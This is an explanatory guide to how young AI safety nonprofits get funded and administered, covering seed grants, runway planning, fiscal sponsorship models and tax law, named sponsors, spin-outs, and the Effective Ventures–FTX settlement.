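# Incubators, fiscal sponsors and shared operations for young AI safety organizations

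## What does a young AI safety organization lack after its first grants?

AI safety organizations, most of them nonprofits, try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Some test AI models for dangerous abilities, some study how to keep these systems under human control, and others work on policy or train new researchers. Few have anything to sell, so most rely on grants. Many begin when a funder pays one or two people to try out an idea for a few months.

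A seed grant is a first grant to start an organization, usually between $20,000 and $300,000. An institutional funder is a large foundation or government body whose grants can support a staffed organization for a year or more. For example, the foundation Coefficient Giving gave the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Two founders with $150,000 have no finance manager, may have only their personal bank accounts, and cannot yet show the results that would justify a grant like Redwood's.

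Several kinds of organization help projects at this stage. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own. An incubator helps founders choose a problem, find partners and start an organization. An operations agency sells finance, hiring, legal setup and similar services to organizations that remain independent. A shared office houses several small organizations, which split the cost of the space and meet people doing related work.

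### Three ways to fail

Some projects fail because they have no legal entity to receive money. A funder may agree to pay an individual, and for a few thousand dollars this is simplest. But the founder then usually owes income tax on the grant and signs every contract personally, and anyone the founder wants to hire has no proper employer. Many larger donors cannot pay an individual at all. US law in effect bars such payments from donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts where many technology workers keep money set aside for giving. Private foundations can make some grants to individuals and to organizations that are not public charities, but these grants require extra checks and reporting.

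Public charity status removes most of these obstacles. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts charitable organizations from income tax and lets donors deduct their gifts. The Internal Revenue Service presumes that a 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation unless it shows that it is a public charity, commonly by drawing at least a third of its support over five years from the public, government or other public charities. Almost any donor can give to a public charity. A new organization can qualify based on the support it expects, but its founders still have to incorporate, appoint a board and file an application, and the answer often takes several months. A project with one rich backer may later struggle to meet the one-third threshold, because gifts from a single private donor generally count as public support only up to 2% of total support.

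Donors can also give money for a specific purpose, creating a restricted fund that the charity may spend only on that purpose. If a foundation gives $100,000 for a study of how to test AI models, the charity cannot use that money to cover the costs of a conference that has gone over budget. A young organization can therefore have plenty of money in the bank but none it may spend on a lawyer, unless the founders included legal fees in the grant budget.

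A project that is a legal entity can still fail because nobody in it can run payroll, accounts and hiring. An employer has to register with the tax authorities wherever its staff live, withhold their taxes and pay them over on schedule, and buy insurance. A charity must also track how it spends each restricted grant and file an annual return or notice, and it automatically loses its tax exemption if it fails to file for three years in a row. In a team of two, this work falls to a founder, who may have to do it in the evenings or may not realize for months that nobody has done it. The founders also have to recruit, which takes even more time.

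A project can keep perfect accounts and still have no next funder. Its work may have disappointed, or the funder may not have reached the application before the money ran out. In either case, the founders do not wait long. EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds with roots in the effective altruism movement, observes that applicants who cannot get money in time may choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

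A fiscal sponsor can provide a legal entity and often payroll, and an operations agency can do the accounts. It is much less clear that either helps a young organization find its next funder.

### Who gives how much

At the end of 2026, founders could seek funding of several sizes. The smallest grants came from BlueDot, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety courses and runs an Incubator Week for founders. BlueDot's *Grants* gives the terms. EA Funds had just opened a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's first call for founders of AI safety organizations, offered more than either. Its terms are in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

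| Programme | Size of grant | Period covered | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | up to $20,000 | one project, event or test | not stated |
| BlueDot, Seed Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | first 6–12 months | about 4 weeks |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | typically below $150,000 | not fixed | no promise yet |
| Coefficient Giving, Tailwind "pre-seed" | $200,000–$2 million | 9–18 months | "rapid" after a pitch meeting |
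| Coefficient Giving, Tailwind "seed" | $2 million–$20 million | 18–36 months | as above |
| Coefficient Giving, Tailwind "scale" | $20 million–$200 million or more | not stated | as above |

The vocabulary is a trap. Coefficient Giving's "seed" funding starts at ten times the largest grant that BlueDot gives under the same name.

BlueDot has made 19 Seed Grants for work in AI safety or biosecurity, totaling $1.5 million and averaging about $79,000. It has also given Career Transition Grants to 84 people, paying them to move full-time into one of those fields. EA Funds sees the same imbalance across AI safety, with plenty of fellowships and courses to develop people but far less support for starting organizations.

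The Transformative AI Fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. EA Funds argues for keeping grants small. The number of people who try to found something depends partly on what they would have to give up, and most must weigh months of uncertain fundraising against a safe job. A first grant of $25,000 often determines whether a pilot runs. Institutional funders rarely make grants that small, yet the large grants they make later depend on someone having made the small one. EA Funds accepts that most of its grants will achieve little, and counts on an occasional great success to make up for the rest.

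The argument is plausible, but EA Funds doesn't say how many pilots ran only because of a $25,000 grant. The new fund also started small, with about $1 million, enough for 40 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000, and was asking donors for more.

Tailwind offers larger sums and asks more of applicants. Individuals and teams without a legal entity can receive pre-seed funding. For seed funding they need an entity, or must be ready to set one up quickly, "either directly or through a 501(c)(3) fiscal sponsor". Founders can therefore put off the legal question only until they seek seed funding. Coefficient Giving invites teams whose idea is going well after three months to apply for seed funding then, even if the pre-seed grant has not ended. It will consider for-profit companies if they are public-benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a social purpose, but warns that such grants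 take longer.

The call in Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* has no closing date. The steps are an expression of interest, an invitation to submit a proposal, and a short pitch meeting, with a fast track to the meeting for the strongest candidates. Coefficient Giving automatically discards submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as AI-written. It does not expect to answer every submission, and it may stop taking new ones if too many arrive. It also expects many of its best leads to come from talent scouts, referrals and events, so a founder who knows nobody in the field starts at some disadvantage.

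### Nine months of money

Runway is the number of months an organization can operate on the money it holds. It is easy to calculate, but its consequences can surprise people who have never run an organization.

In a hypothetical case, two founders receive $150,000 on the first day of month 1 and immediately spend $6,000 on a lawyer, filing fees and insurance. Each founder earns $6,000 a month. Payroll taxes and health insurance add $2,200 a month, two desks $800, and computing, software and travel $1,000. Monthly costs total $16,000, so the remaining $144,000 lasts nine months.

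The founders have to apply for their next grant by the end of month 6 if the funder takes eight weeks to decide and another four to sign the agreement and send the money, about three months in total. BlueDot decides on Seed Grants in about four weeks. Astralis Foundation promised a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight for *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call that closed in October 2026 and offered mostly grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

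This assumes that the first funder says yes. If it refuses, a second application takes another eight weeks, so the founders must send the first by the end of month 4 to leave time for it. That gives them four months to produce something worth showing, minus the time spent on incorporation and bank forms. Applying to several funders at once helps, but it is hard to plan around a funder that may never reply.

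Hiring leaves even less time to secure new funding. If the founders hire a third person at the start of month 4, at a full cost of $8,000 a month, spending rises to $24,000 a month and the money runs out at the end of month 7. To leave room for one refusal, they would need to apply by the end of month 2, before the new hire starts.

### The $40 billion projection

Far more money may be coming. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that wealth from AI companies could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He was using a May estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and that donors would spend about a tenth of that each year. The $40 billion covers every cause, from global health to animal welfare. Stan (2026),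 in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that the estimate depended on both companies going public.

Anthropic went public in November. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, put the company's value at its debut at $1.5 trillion and its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027, so a project whose money runs out this winter should not count on donations from them.

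Nobody knows how fast the rest will come. In a July debate that appears in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger said the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure suggests. His opponent, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich, pointed out that in earlier waves of wealth even the rich tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, the $400 billion in assets that Berger took as a rough total would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Reich expects much of the money to sit in donor-advised funds, which don't have to pay anything out. Berger replied that such funds pay out around 20% a year on average, and Reich countered that some accounts still go untouched for a lifetime.

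Even a modest share of this wealth would greatly increase funding for AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts all philanthropic spending on the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion. One eighth of Berger's $40 billion would match that in a single year. The wealth could also shrink. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One respondent passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's established donors are also heavily invested in AI. If so, a crash would hurt old and new funders together, and a young organization could not easily turn from one to the other.

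### Is money still the scarce input?

Several funders think money is not the main shortage. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, lukeprog (2026), a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, expected the foundation to direct around $1 billion from its main partner, Good Ventures, to AI grants that year. According to lukeprog, it lacked staff to examine proposals and founders to run dozens of projects it already wanted to exist. For each grantmaker it failed to hire, tens of millions of dollars usually sat in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* names talent as the bottleneck, and EA Funds names organizations. Constellation, which runs a Founders Residency in Berkeley, ranks the right colleagues and candid feedback above money at this stage.

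Funders can move very quickly when they find the right founder. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a $10 million grant, approved 12 days after the first conversation, to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute. Tsimerman holds a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and most founders are unlikely to get funding as quickly.

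Each of these organizations has a stake in its answer. The post by lukeprog was a job advertisement, EA Funds was raising money to start organizations, and Constellation offers company and advice.

Some readers of the post disagreed. The writer Scott Alexander named five established groups, including the AI testing organizations METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million, and asked how money could be plentiful if they still needed it. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers. That is 28 workers per grantmaker, or roughly three organizations of ordinary size, which does not sound unmanageable. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that finding a founder and building a new organization takes far more time than reading an application.

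According to lukeprog, a group that Coefficient Giving rates highly may still be short of money because no one will have time to review its request soon. Some groups also want a second funder for financial security, but money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is harder to find.

Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different sums. Large funders hold more money than they can responsibly hand out, while the fund that makes $25,000 grants started with $1 million. The two founders in month 6 most need a few hours of a grantmaker's attention, but helping them is a poor use of that grantmaker's time. Lukeprog estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would direct more than $30 million in the first year. In grants of $150,000, that would mean at least 200 decisions, or about four a week.

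## How does a fiscal sponsor house a project?

Arts and social-service groups were using fiscal sponsors decades before AI safety organizations did, for the same reason: a project with a year of work planned may not want to spend six months becoming a charity.

### Whose money is it?

Legally, the grant belongs to the sponsor. Much of what founders find irritating about sponsorship follows from this.

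If a donor gives money to a charity on condition that it passes the money to someone else, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats the charity as a conduit and the gift as going straight from the donor to the final recipient. The donor then loses the tax deduction unless that recipient is also a charity. To avoid this, the first charity must keep "control and discretion" over the money, which means it must be free to refuse to pass it on.

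Two old IRS rulings show how a charity can fund another organization's projects while keeping control of the money. In *Rev. Rul. 66-79* (1966), an American charity raised money for research projects at a foreign organization. Its board approved each project before anyone asked donors for money. The charity also required regular accounts, kept the right to withdraw its approval and spend the money elsewhere, and refused gifts that donors required it to pass to the foreign organization. The IRS ruled that donors could deduct their gifts. *Rev. Rul. 68-489* (1968) confirmed that a charity can fund groups that are not charities and keep its own tax exemption if it limits the money to specific projects that serve its own purposes, keeps control of the money, and keeps records of the spending.

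The IRS has revoked charities' tax exemptions over this. One charity had sponsored donor-directed funds and projects (*Determination Letter 201922038*, 2019). Another case involved fiscal sponsorships, payments and acts of civil disobedience (*Determination Letter 201712014*, 2017).

In *Fiscal Sponsorship*, the standard guide to the practice, the lawyer Gregory Colvin (1993) objected to the older name "fiscal agent" because an agent takes orders from someone else, whereas here the charity has to be in charge. He also noted a tension between federal tax law, which stresses the sponsor's freedom to redirect the money, and state charitable trust law, which stresses the sponsor's promises to donors. One solution is a restricted fund. The sponsor decides in advance that the project serves its own purposes and commits the money to that project, but keeps the right to bring in other people if the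 original team doesn't do the work. A grant for a study of AI testing therefore still funds that study even if people other than the founders carry it out.

### Two forms of sponsorship

Colvin described six forms of sponsorship and gave each a letter. *Models of Fiscal Sponsorship*, by the National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, identifies two as the most common. In comprehensive sponsorship, Colvin's Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. In grant-relationship sponsorship, Model C, the project is a separate person or organization and the sponsor makes grants to it.

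| | Comprehensive (Model A) | Grant-relationship (Model C) |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the staff? | the sponsor | the project |
| Who owns equipment, code and copyrights? | the sponsor, unless the agreement gives them to someone else | the project |
| Who answers for debts and lawsuits? | the sponsor | the project; the sponsor answers only for choosing, paying and monitoring it |
| Who files tax returns? | the sponsor, whose own return covers the project | the project files its own and pays its own employment taxes |
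| How does the money move? | the sponsor pays the bills | the sponsor pays grants, sometimes only as reimbursement |

Grant-relationship sponsorship suits a group that already has a company or a foreign nonprofit, with its own payroll and insurance. It does little for two founders who have none of these, because they would still lack an employer. It is also easier to get wrong, for example by winning a grant before finding a sponsor. The sponsor should approve the project and sign a grant agreement before anyone approaches a donor. New York Lawyers for the Public Interest, in *Fiscal Sponsorship* (2020), advises that the sponsor submit proposals and reports to donors.

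Nonprofit Law Blog's *A Deeper Examination Model C Fiscal Sponsorship* adds that the outside group should not raise money for itself, since that would make the sponsor a mere conduit. The group's members can raise money as individuals acting for the sponsor. The sponsor also usually cannot give the group a general grant to spend as it likes, because the group is not itself bound by charity law.

Comprehensive sponsorship avoids most of these problems, and Colvin considered it the form least open to challenge by the IRS. But it exposes the sponsor to each project's legal and reputational risks. A lawsuit against one project can reach money that the sponsor needs for the others, and a scandal in one can embarrass them all, so sponsors tend to be cautious. *The Models*, a summary of the current edition of Colvin's book, describes a newer form that reduces the legal risk. The sponsor puts the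 project in a limited liability company that it wholly owns. The company counts as part of the sponsor for federal tax reporting but protects the sponsor from the project's liabilities.

The sponsor's board has final authority over a project, though sponsors often promise founders autonomy and usually leave daily management to a project director or a committee. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* gives the example of a sponsor that dislikes the direction of its community garden project and can change that direction as it sees fit.

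### New rules in Washington

Neither the tax code nor the Treasury's regulations mention fiscal sponsorship, according to the House Ways and Means Committee in *H.R. 9721, Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). That may change, as the Treasury announced plans in April 2026 to make charities report their sponsorships on Form 990, the annual return. *Treasury Announces Form 990 Transparency Initiative to Expose Hidden Funding* calls the arrangements lawful but cites worries in Congress that some of them hide who runs a project and who controls its money.

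According to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9721* (2026), the bill would require a sponsor to report each arrangement's parties (other than individuals), activities, dates and yearly sums, and to name the officer who manages it. Today a sponsor must name an American organization to which it grants more than $5,000, but not a foreign one. The bill would also tax sponsors that pass money to a named outside group without keeping control of it, at 20% of the transfer plus another 100% if they failed to correct the mistake. On an improper $300,000 transfer, the tax would be $60,000, plus another $300,000 if the mistake went uncorrected. This risk applies mainly to grant-relationship sponsorship, because in the comprehensive form money leaves the sponsor only to pay bills.

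The committee approved the bill by 23 votes to 15 on July 22, according to its *Votes of the Committee* (2026). Adler & Colvin's *H.R. 9721 Fiscal Sponsorship in the Halls of Congress* (2026) reports that nonprofit leaders want Congress to withdraw the bill and work with them on a clearer version. The bill was still a proposal when Nonprofit Law Blog's *Highlights from the 2026 ABA Fall Tax Meeting* (2026) appeared in October, and its rules would apply only to tax years starting after 2027. Founders choosing a sponsor now can reasonably ask how the sponsor documents its control over projects.

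### A $300,000 grant, step by step

Suppose a foundation wants to give $300,000 for a one-year study of how to test AI models. The project lead lives in California, and the only other researcher lives in Brazil. They have no legal entity and choose comprehensive sponsorship.

Applicants first send the sponsor an expression of interest. At Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit whose Special Projects team sponsors outside projects, the form takes five to ten minutes. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, the organization asked for forms by January 6 and promised to reply about the next stage by January 10. Convergence Analysis, a US nonprofit that researches AI safety and sponsors a few outside teams, asks for a short description of the program, its funder and its timeline.

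Founders can get stuck because the foundation needs a charity it can pay, while the sponsor wants to know who will fund the project. Rethink Priorities accepts projects whose founders expect funding but don't yet have it, so founders should write to sponsors while the foundation is still deciding. If they wait for the award, the vetting will use up time they had planned for research.

The sponsor then checks that the work is charitable and fits its own mission. Politics is a common obstacle. Ashgro's *FAQs* explains that Ashgro, which specializes in AI safety, can support nonpartisan policy research but not candidates for office, and can do only a limited amount to influence legislation. A study of AI testing should therefore pass easily, but a campaign for a particular AI bill might not. A sponsor may also turn down a charitable project that could bring lawsuits or bad publicity on its other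 projects, or because its staff are busy.

The founders and the sponsor then make an agreement that covers the fee, the reports, who approves spending, and how the project can leave. The part on intellectual property is worth reading closely. *Fiscal Sponsorship Overview* (2026), from Superbloom, a nonprofit outside AI safety, gives a typical rule that the sponsor owns whatever the project creates unless a written agreement says otherwise. In this project, that could mean the test software, the data and the name. Before negotiating, founders can see ordinary terms in Stanford Law School's *Fiscal sponsorship*, a collection of sample documents with separate agreements for a single project manager and for a committee.

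The foundation now signs its own grant agreement with the sponsor and sends it the $300,000. The sponsor records the money in a restricted fund for the study and moves its fee, in this example 10% or $30,000, into its general budget. Colvin points out that the sponsor is not really charging anyone, because it already owns the money. The sponsor can take the fee only if the donor's terms allow it, so a foundation that limits overhead can hold up the grant at this point. The founders have $270,000 to spend, which is too little if they promised $300,000 worth of research.

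The project lead becomes an employee of the sponsor, which runs payroll, withholds taxes and provides benefits. A salary of $100,000 costs the fund about $120,000 with payroll taxes and insurance. The sponsor's tax exemption does not cover its staff, so the lead pays ordinary income tax on the salary.

A sponsor with no legal entity in Brazil can hire a researcher there through an employer of record, a company that legally employs the researcher on the sponsor's behalf. The company signs the contract with the researcher, pays salary and local taxes, and bills the sponsor, while the project lead decides what the researcher works on. If salary and taxes come to $80,000 a year and the company charges $600 a month, the position costs $87,200 a year. The contract has to follow Brazilian law on things like leave and dismissal, and the researcher can't start as an employee until it is ready. Hiring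 the researcher as a contractor would be quicker, but the sponsor may owe back taxes and fines if the authorities decide the job was really employment.

If the researcher wants to move to California, the sponsor can apply for a work visa. Rethink Priorities does this for the US and the UK but does not guarantee the outcome. The founders need a plan in case the application fails. The simplest is for the researcher to stay in Brazil.

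After both salaries, $62,800 remains for computing, travel and a workshop. The founders send invoices and receipts to the sponsor, which checks them against the budget and the donor's restrictions and then pays the bills. Ashgro has an online portal where project leads can see how much money they have left. Each approval takes time, and a sponsor may refuse a purchase that breaks its travel policy or falls outside the purpose of the grant.

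The sponsor received the grant, so it owes the foundation a report at the end of the year. In practice, the project lead writes about the research and the sponsor supplies the accounts. Project staff can also take the lead in writing the next grant application, but Colvin warns that their promises to donors may bind the sponsor, so the sponsor will want to read it first. Rethink Priorities coordinates and reviews applications but will not write them or speak to funders for a project, so the founders still have to find their next grant themselves.

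### Which sponsors take AI safety projects?

AI safety founders have at least seven sponsors to consider. Besides Rethink Priorities, Ashgro and Convergence Analysis, they include the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a public charity that works mainly with university researchers, and SparkWell, a program of the nonprofit Anti Entropy. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for AI safety founders, also lists Beacon, for researchers working on catastrophic risks, and Players Philanthropy Fund, a large sponsor that takes charitable projects of all kinds.

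| Sponsor | Form | Whom it admits | Countries | Size and openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | comprehensive | projects that fit its mission and have or expect funding | US and UK entities; employer of record elsewhere | 15 projects by end of 2025; accepting expressions of interest |
| Ashgro | comprehensive, in general | grant-funded AI safety projects that are small or temporary | most | open to inquiries |
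| BERI | free university support; also fiscal sponsorship | research groups working on existential risk, especially at universities | worldwide | over 105 groups and projects supported |
| Convergence Analysis | resembles comprehensive | charitable work on AI safety, AI governance or existential risk | not stated | a handful of teams; open to inquiries |
| SparkWell | resembles comprehensive | nonprofit projects that plan to become independent | US charity; projects in Brazil and Asia | six projects at launch |
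| Beacon | not stated | researchers working on catastrophic risks | not stated | not stated |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | not stated | charitable projects in any field | worldwide | over 600 projects |

The last column mostly counts projects that a sponsor has already taken, so founders still have to ask whether it has room for another.

Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* describes the widest range of services, well beyond what the law requires of a sponsor. The team receives grants, keeps the accounts, handles tax and legal compliance, runs payroll and benefits, signs contracts and pays invoices. It also runs hiring rounds, supports visa applications, organizes events, trains managers, sets up performance reviews, helps with budgets and business plans, and writes newsletters and website text.

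By the end of 2025 the team had received 195 expressions of interest in fiscal sponsorship and supported 15 projects, about one for every 13 inquiries. This ratio differs from an acceptance rate because some applicants presumably failed to get their grant, chose another sponsor or set up their own charity, and Rethink Priorities has also launched projects itself. But with five staff, the team could hardly have taken on most applicants.

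Those 15 projects had spent $19.7 million in direct costs, an average of $1.3 million each. A few large projects may account for much of that spending, since the team has sponsored the AI testing organization Apollo Research and the research group Epoch. The team had brought 114 people onto the projects' staff and recruited 42 of them itself. It had finished 16 hiring rounds and had three more under way. It had also obtained 32 US and UK visas and run 20 in-person events for 500 people in total. It does not publish how many visa applications failed, which an overseas founder would want to know.

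Founders seem to most value the time that sponsorship saves them. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, credited Rethink Priorities' team with freeing hundreds of hours that Epoch would otherwise have spent on operations. Rethink Priorities chose that testimonial, but the claim is believable because Epoch was hiring quickly.

Ashgro aims to serve smaller projects and gives two examples of a good fit: an independent researcher with a grant, and a new five-person organization working on AI policy. The projects it has sponsored include the information site AI Safety Info and the research group Timaeus, and it quotes praise from both. AI Safety Info's coordinator mentions help with paying a global team, which the founders in California and Brazil would also find difficult.

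BERI helps university groups, which already have a legal home and an employer but may struggle to buy software or hire research help through university channels. Free of charge, it buys equipment, software and food for the groups it selects, pays for travel and hires experts. At least in the past, it chose groups through application rounds with a deadline, so a group that missed the deadline could not count on help that year.

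Convergence Analysis sponsors projects on a smaller scale. Impala's *Convergence Analysis*, which draws on the organization's tax return, puts the 2023 figure for one sponsored project, Modeling Cooperation, at $113,600. The organization has also sponsored a pandemic-defense project and a research partnership with a team in Oxford.

SparkWell admits projects for 6, 12 or 24 months and expects them to become independent by the end. It judges them on likely impact, team and fit with the program, and gives each one a mentor. AI Safety Brazil was among its first six projects, which also included work on farmed fish and lung disease. SparkWell cannot directly support for-profit companies, but it may be able to support a charitable part of a mixed venture.

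Ashgro looks like the natural first choice for the two founders with $300,000. They could also write to Rethink Priorities if they expect to grow quickly, or to SparkWell if they already know they want their own organization. Because many applications fail, a second one is worth the five to ten minutes it takes.

### Why not become a charity?

Some founders could do without a fiscal sponsor. A small American project can form a nonprofit corporation in its home state fairly quickly. If it expects to take in no more than $50,000 a year, it can usually apply for charity status on Form 1023-EZ, the short version of the application. The IRS often answers within months and rarely refuses a project with an ordinary charitable plan. If the founders apply within 27 months of forming the corporation, approval is backdated to the day they formed it. They then pay no sponsor's fee, own their work, choose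 their own software, and aren't exposed to lawsuits against a sponsor's other projects.

Sponsors would reply that few projects are so simple. A $300,000 grant is far above the limit for the short form, so these founders would have to file the full application. Many donors will not pay until the approval letter arrives, even if the approval also covers the preceding months. The founders might also fail the public support test because all their money comes from one foundation. Colvin expects any project funded entirely by fewer than five private donors to fail it.

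Charity status also doesn't help with payroll, the researcher in Brazil or the visa. It adds an annual filing, and if the study ends after a year, the founders have to close down a corporation.

The sponsors' reply is convincing for this project, which has one donor, staff in two countries and a start date. It is much weaker for two people in the same state who have $40,000 from several donors and can wait a few months. It is also weaker for large budgets, because a 10% fee on $1 million a year is $100,000, enough to hire someone to do the administration. Founders can also receive their first grant through a sponsor while they apply for their own status, as long as the agreement lets them take the money, staff and contracts with them when they leave.

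## How does a project leave a sponsor, and what if the sponsor fails?

The founders of a project under comprehensive sponsorship can resign at any time, but the grant money, the laptops and usually the test software stay with the sponsor unless it agrees to transfer them. A spin-out moves the project, with its staff, money and contracts, into its own legal entity. Founders are probably thinking least about leaving when they sign with a sponsor, but that is when they accept most of the terms of a future spin-out.

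### What the agreement has to contain

Founders need a sponsorship agreement that gives them the right to end it and requires the sponsor to transfer whatever is left to a successor both sides accept. Without such a clause, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiscal Sponsorship Exits*, founders who want to leave may have little recourse if the sponsor objects. The sponsor could dismiss them and grant the money to another organization doing compatible work. Such endings are rare, partly because the sponsor must still spend restricted funds on their purpose and may struggle to do that without the people who ran the project.

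Even a good exit clause leaves the sponsor with close to a veto over the transfer. The sponsor is responsible for where its charitable assets go, so it will want a successor with 501(c)(3) status, a matching mission and trustworthy leaders. Founders can limit this power by writing those requirements into the agreement. They can also ask whether the sponsor would accept a successor whose application for charity status is still pending, since some sponsors might do so with extra checks.

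The agreement should also cover debts that nobody knows about yet. Someone hurt at a project's workshop, for example, may not sue until a year later. Nonprofit Law Blog suggests a compromise in which the successor takes on past liabilities only up to the value of the assets it receives. Sponsors may also hold back some cash for late bills, often for a few months. Suppose the founders in California and Brazil leave with $90,000 unspent and costs of $22,500 a month, which gives them four months of runway. If the sponsor keeps $15,000 for three months, they start with about 3.3 months of runway. A cap on the holdback and a release date are worth asking for.

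### The move, in order

The founders first incorporate a nonprofit and appoint a board, which takes over supervision from the sponsor's board. They then apply for charity status. Until they receive it, the project stays with the sponsor and the new organization is mostly inactive. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* warns against giving the new organization exactly the same name as the project before the move, because a regulator may see two bodies raising money under one name as a sign of fraud. The founders can use a slightly different name at first and adopt the project's name after the move.

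Charity status and the other formalities usually determine how long it takes to leave a sponsor. Astera Institute, which publishes a playbook for new nonprofits, recommends three to six months of planning. The project should also open a bank account early, since this can take time and the sponsor cannot pay an organization without one.

The founders and the sponsor then check whether each grant agreement requires the donor to approve a transfer. If a foundation still owes an installment, it may need to sign a new agreement with the new charity. If transferring a grant would conflict with the donor's intent, the project may have to spend the money before it leaves.

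The sponsor then transfers the restricted funds as an exit grant, under a separate grant agreement. It will probably do this after the official spin-out date, once it has paid the last invoices and knows the final balance. The new organization therefore needs other money for its first payroll. Leaving is often simpler under grant-relationship sponsorship. According to *Transfers in and out*, an extract from Colvin's book, the sponsor may hold so little by the end that it can close the fund and grant the balance to the new charity.

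Staff usually resign effective on the spin-out date and start new contracts the next day. NOPI's *Transferring from another fiscal sponsor* points out that they have no automatic right to a new job. The old sponsor must pay out their unused leave unless the new employer takes it over. The researcher in Brazil would need a new arrangement between the employer of record and the new charity.

Visas can delay a project's departure. The H-1B, a common US visa for skilled workers, ties its holder to a particular employer, so the new organization has to file its own petition. New H-1Bs are capped each year, but universities and some nonprofit research organizations are exempt. If the new organization does not qualify for the exemption, a researcher hired by an exempt sponsor may have to enter the lottery for a capped visa. An immigration lawyer should review the staff's visas before anyone sets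 a departure date.

The sponsor also has to sign over the intellectual property, sometimes after an outside valuation. Transferring personal data may require the consent of the people it describes, and some suppliers will insist on a new contract. The new charity needs its own insurance from the first day. The sponsor's policy may still cover earlier events, but Nonprofit Law Blog warns that it might not pay if someone else has promised to cover the sponsor's losses. Founders would benefit from having a lawyer check that promise before they make it.

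Hive, a small charity in the animal-advocacy movement, took about nine months to spin out Sentient Futures, a project on AI and animals. Hive's *What We Learned Spinning Out a Project* suggests that three to five months would often be enough, and that the hardest part was deciding to do it. While Sentient Futures waited for charity status, Hive switched to a regranting arrangement, which let the project begin operating separately, but some funders couldn't tell whether the two were still one organization.

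### Giving What We Can's departure

Giving What We Can encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. In 2011, it and the career-advice group 80,000 Hours created the charity that later became Effective Ventures, which came to sponsor about a dozen projects. In December 2023, Giving What We Can announced that it would leave Effective Ventures and estimated that most of the transition would take 12 months.

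Giving What We Can had already registered its US charity by then, so the work of leaving its sponsor began earlier. In the UK, it reports that it incorporated a company on January 25, 2024, and obtained charity registration on April 23. Effective Ventures kept running the UK operation until August 25, four months after the new charity was registered.

Giving What We Can still had to transfer its brand, databases, website, contracts and donation platform, and recruit new boards. Each of the other charitable programs it raises money for also had to join the new entities before the switch. Impact Ops, an operations agency, helped with the move. On August 31, Giving What We Can (2024) announced that the spin-out was complete, although its Canadian entity was still waiting for charitable status. It already reported more control over its costs and faster processing of some donations.

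The public part of the process took about nine months. 80,000 Hours announced its own departure in the same month and finished in 2025, by which time it had set up two UK entities (80,000 Hours, 2025). Both were established organizations with paid staff and a sponsor that wanted them to leave. A two-person project has far less to move but no one to spare for the work.

### One donor's collapse

Giving What We Can said it left Effective Ventures partly to better manage its own legal and reputational risks. Effective Ventures' projects had shared those risks, which became clear when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later convicted of fraud. Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, had received about $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation that year. One trustee of the British charity was the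 foundation's chief executive, and another was an unpaid adviser to the foundation.

The Charity Commission, the British regulator, opened an inquiry on December 19, 2022, and published its findings on May 22, 2024. Its *Charity Inquiry* (2024) concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity's money, and found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX's gifts. But the charity had not required new trustees to declare conflicts until October 2022, had no dedicated finance team until 2022, and had not followed its own financial policies as its income grew.

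The American side was no better prepared. Zach Robinson, who became chief executive of Effective Ventures US in January 2023, later described the crisis in a post, *EA organizations often underrate experience relative to “intelligence” and “value alignment”* (2024). Before FTX collapsed, neither charity had a chief executive, though the projects' budgets totaled more than $100 million. Some projects had spent money that FTX's foundation had promised but never sent, in effect using up general funds that Effective Ventures had not assigned to them.

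In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that its British and American charities had paid FTX's bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity paid $4,246,503 and the American one paid the remaining $22.54 million. The money came either from FTX's own gifts or from donors who had agreed to this use, so the projects did not have to give up other donations. Another sponsor might not find donors willing to pay for such a settlement.

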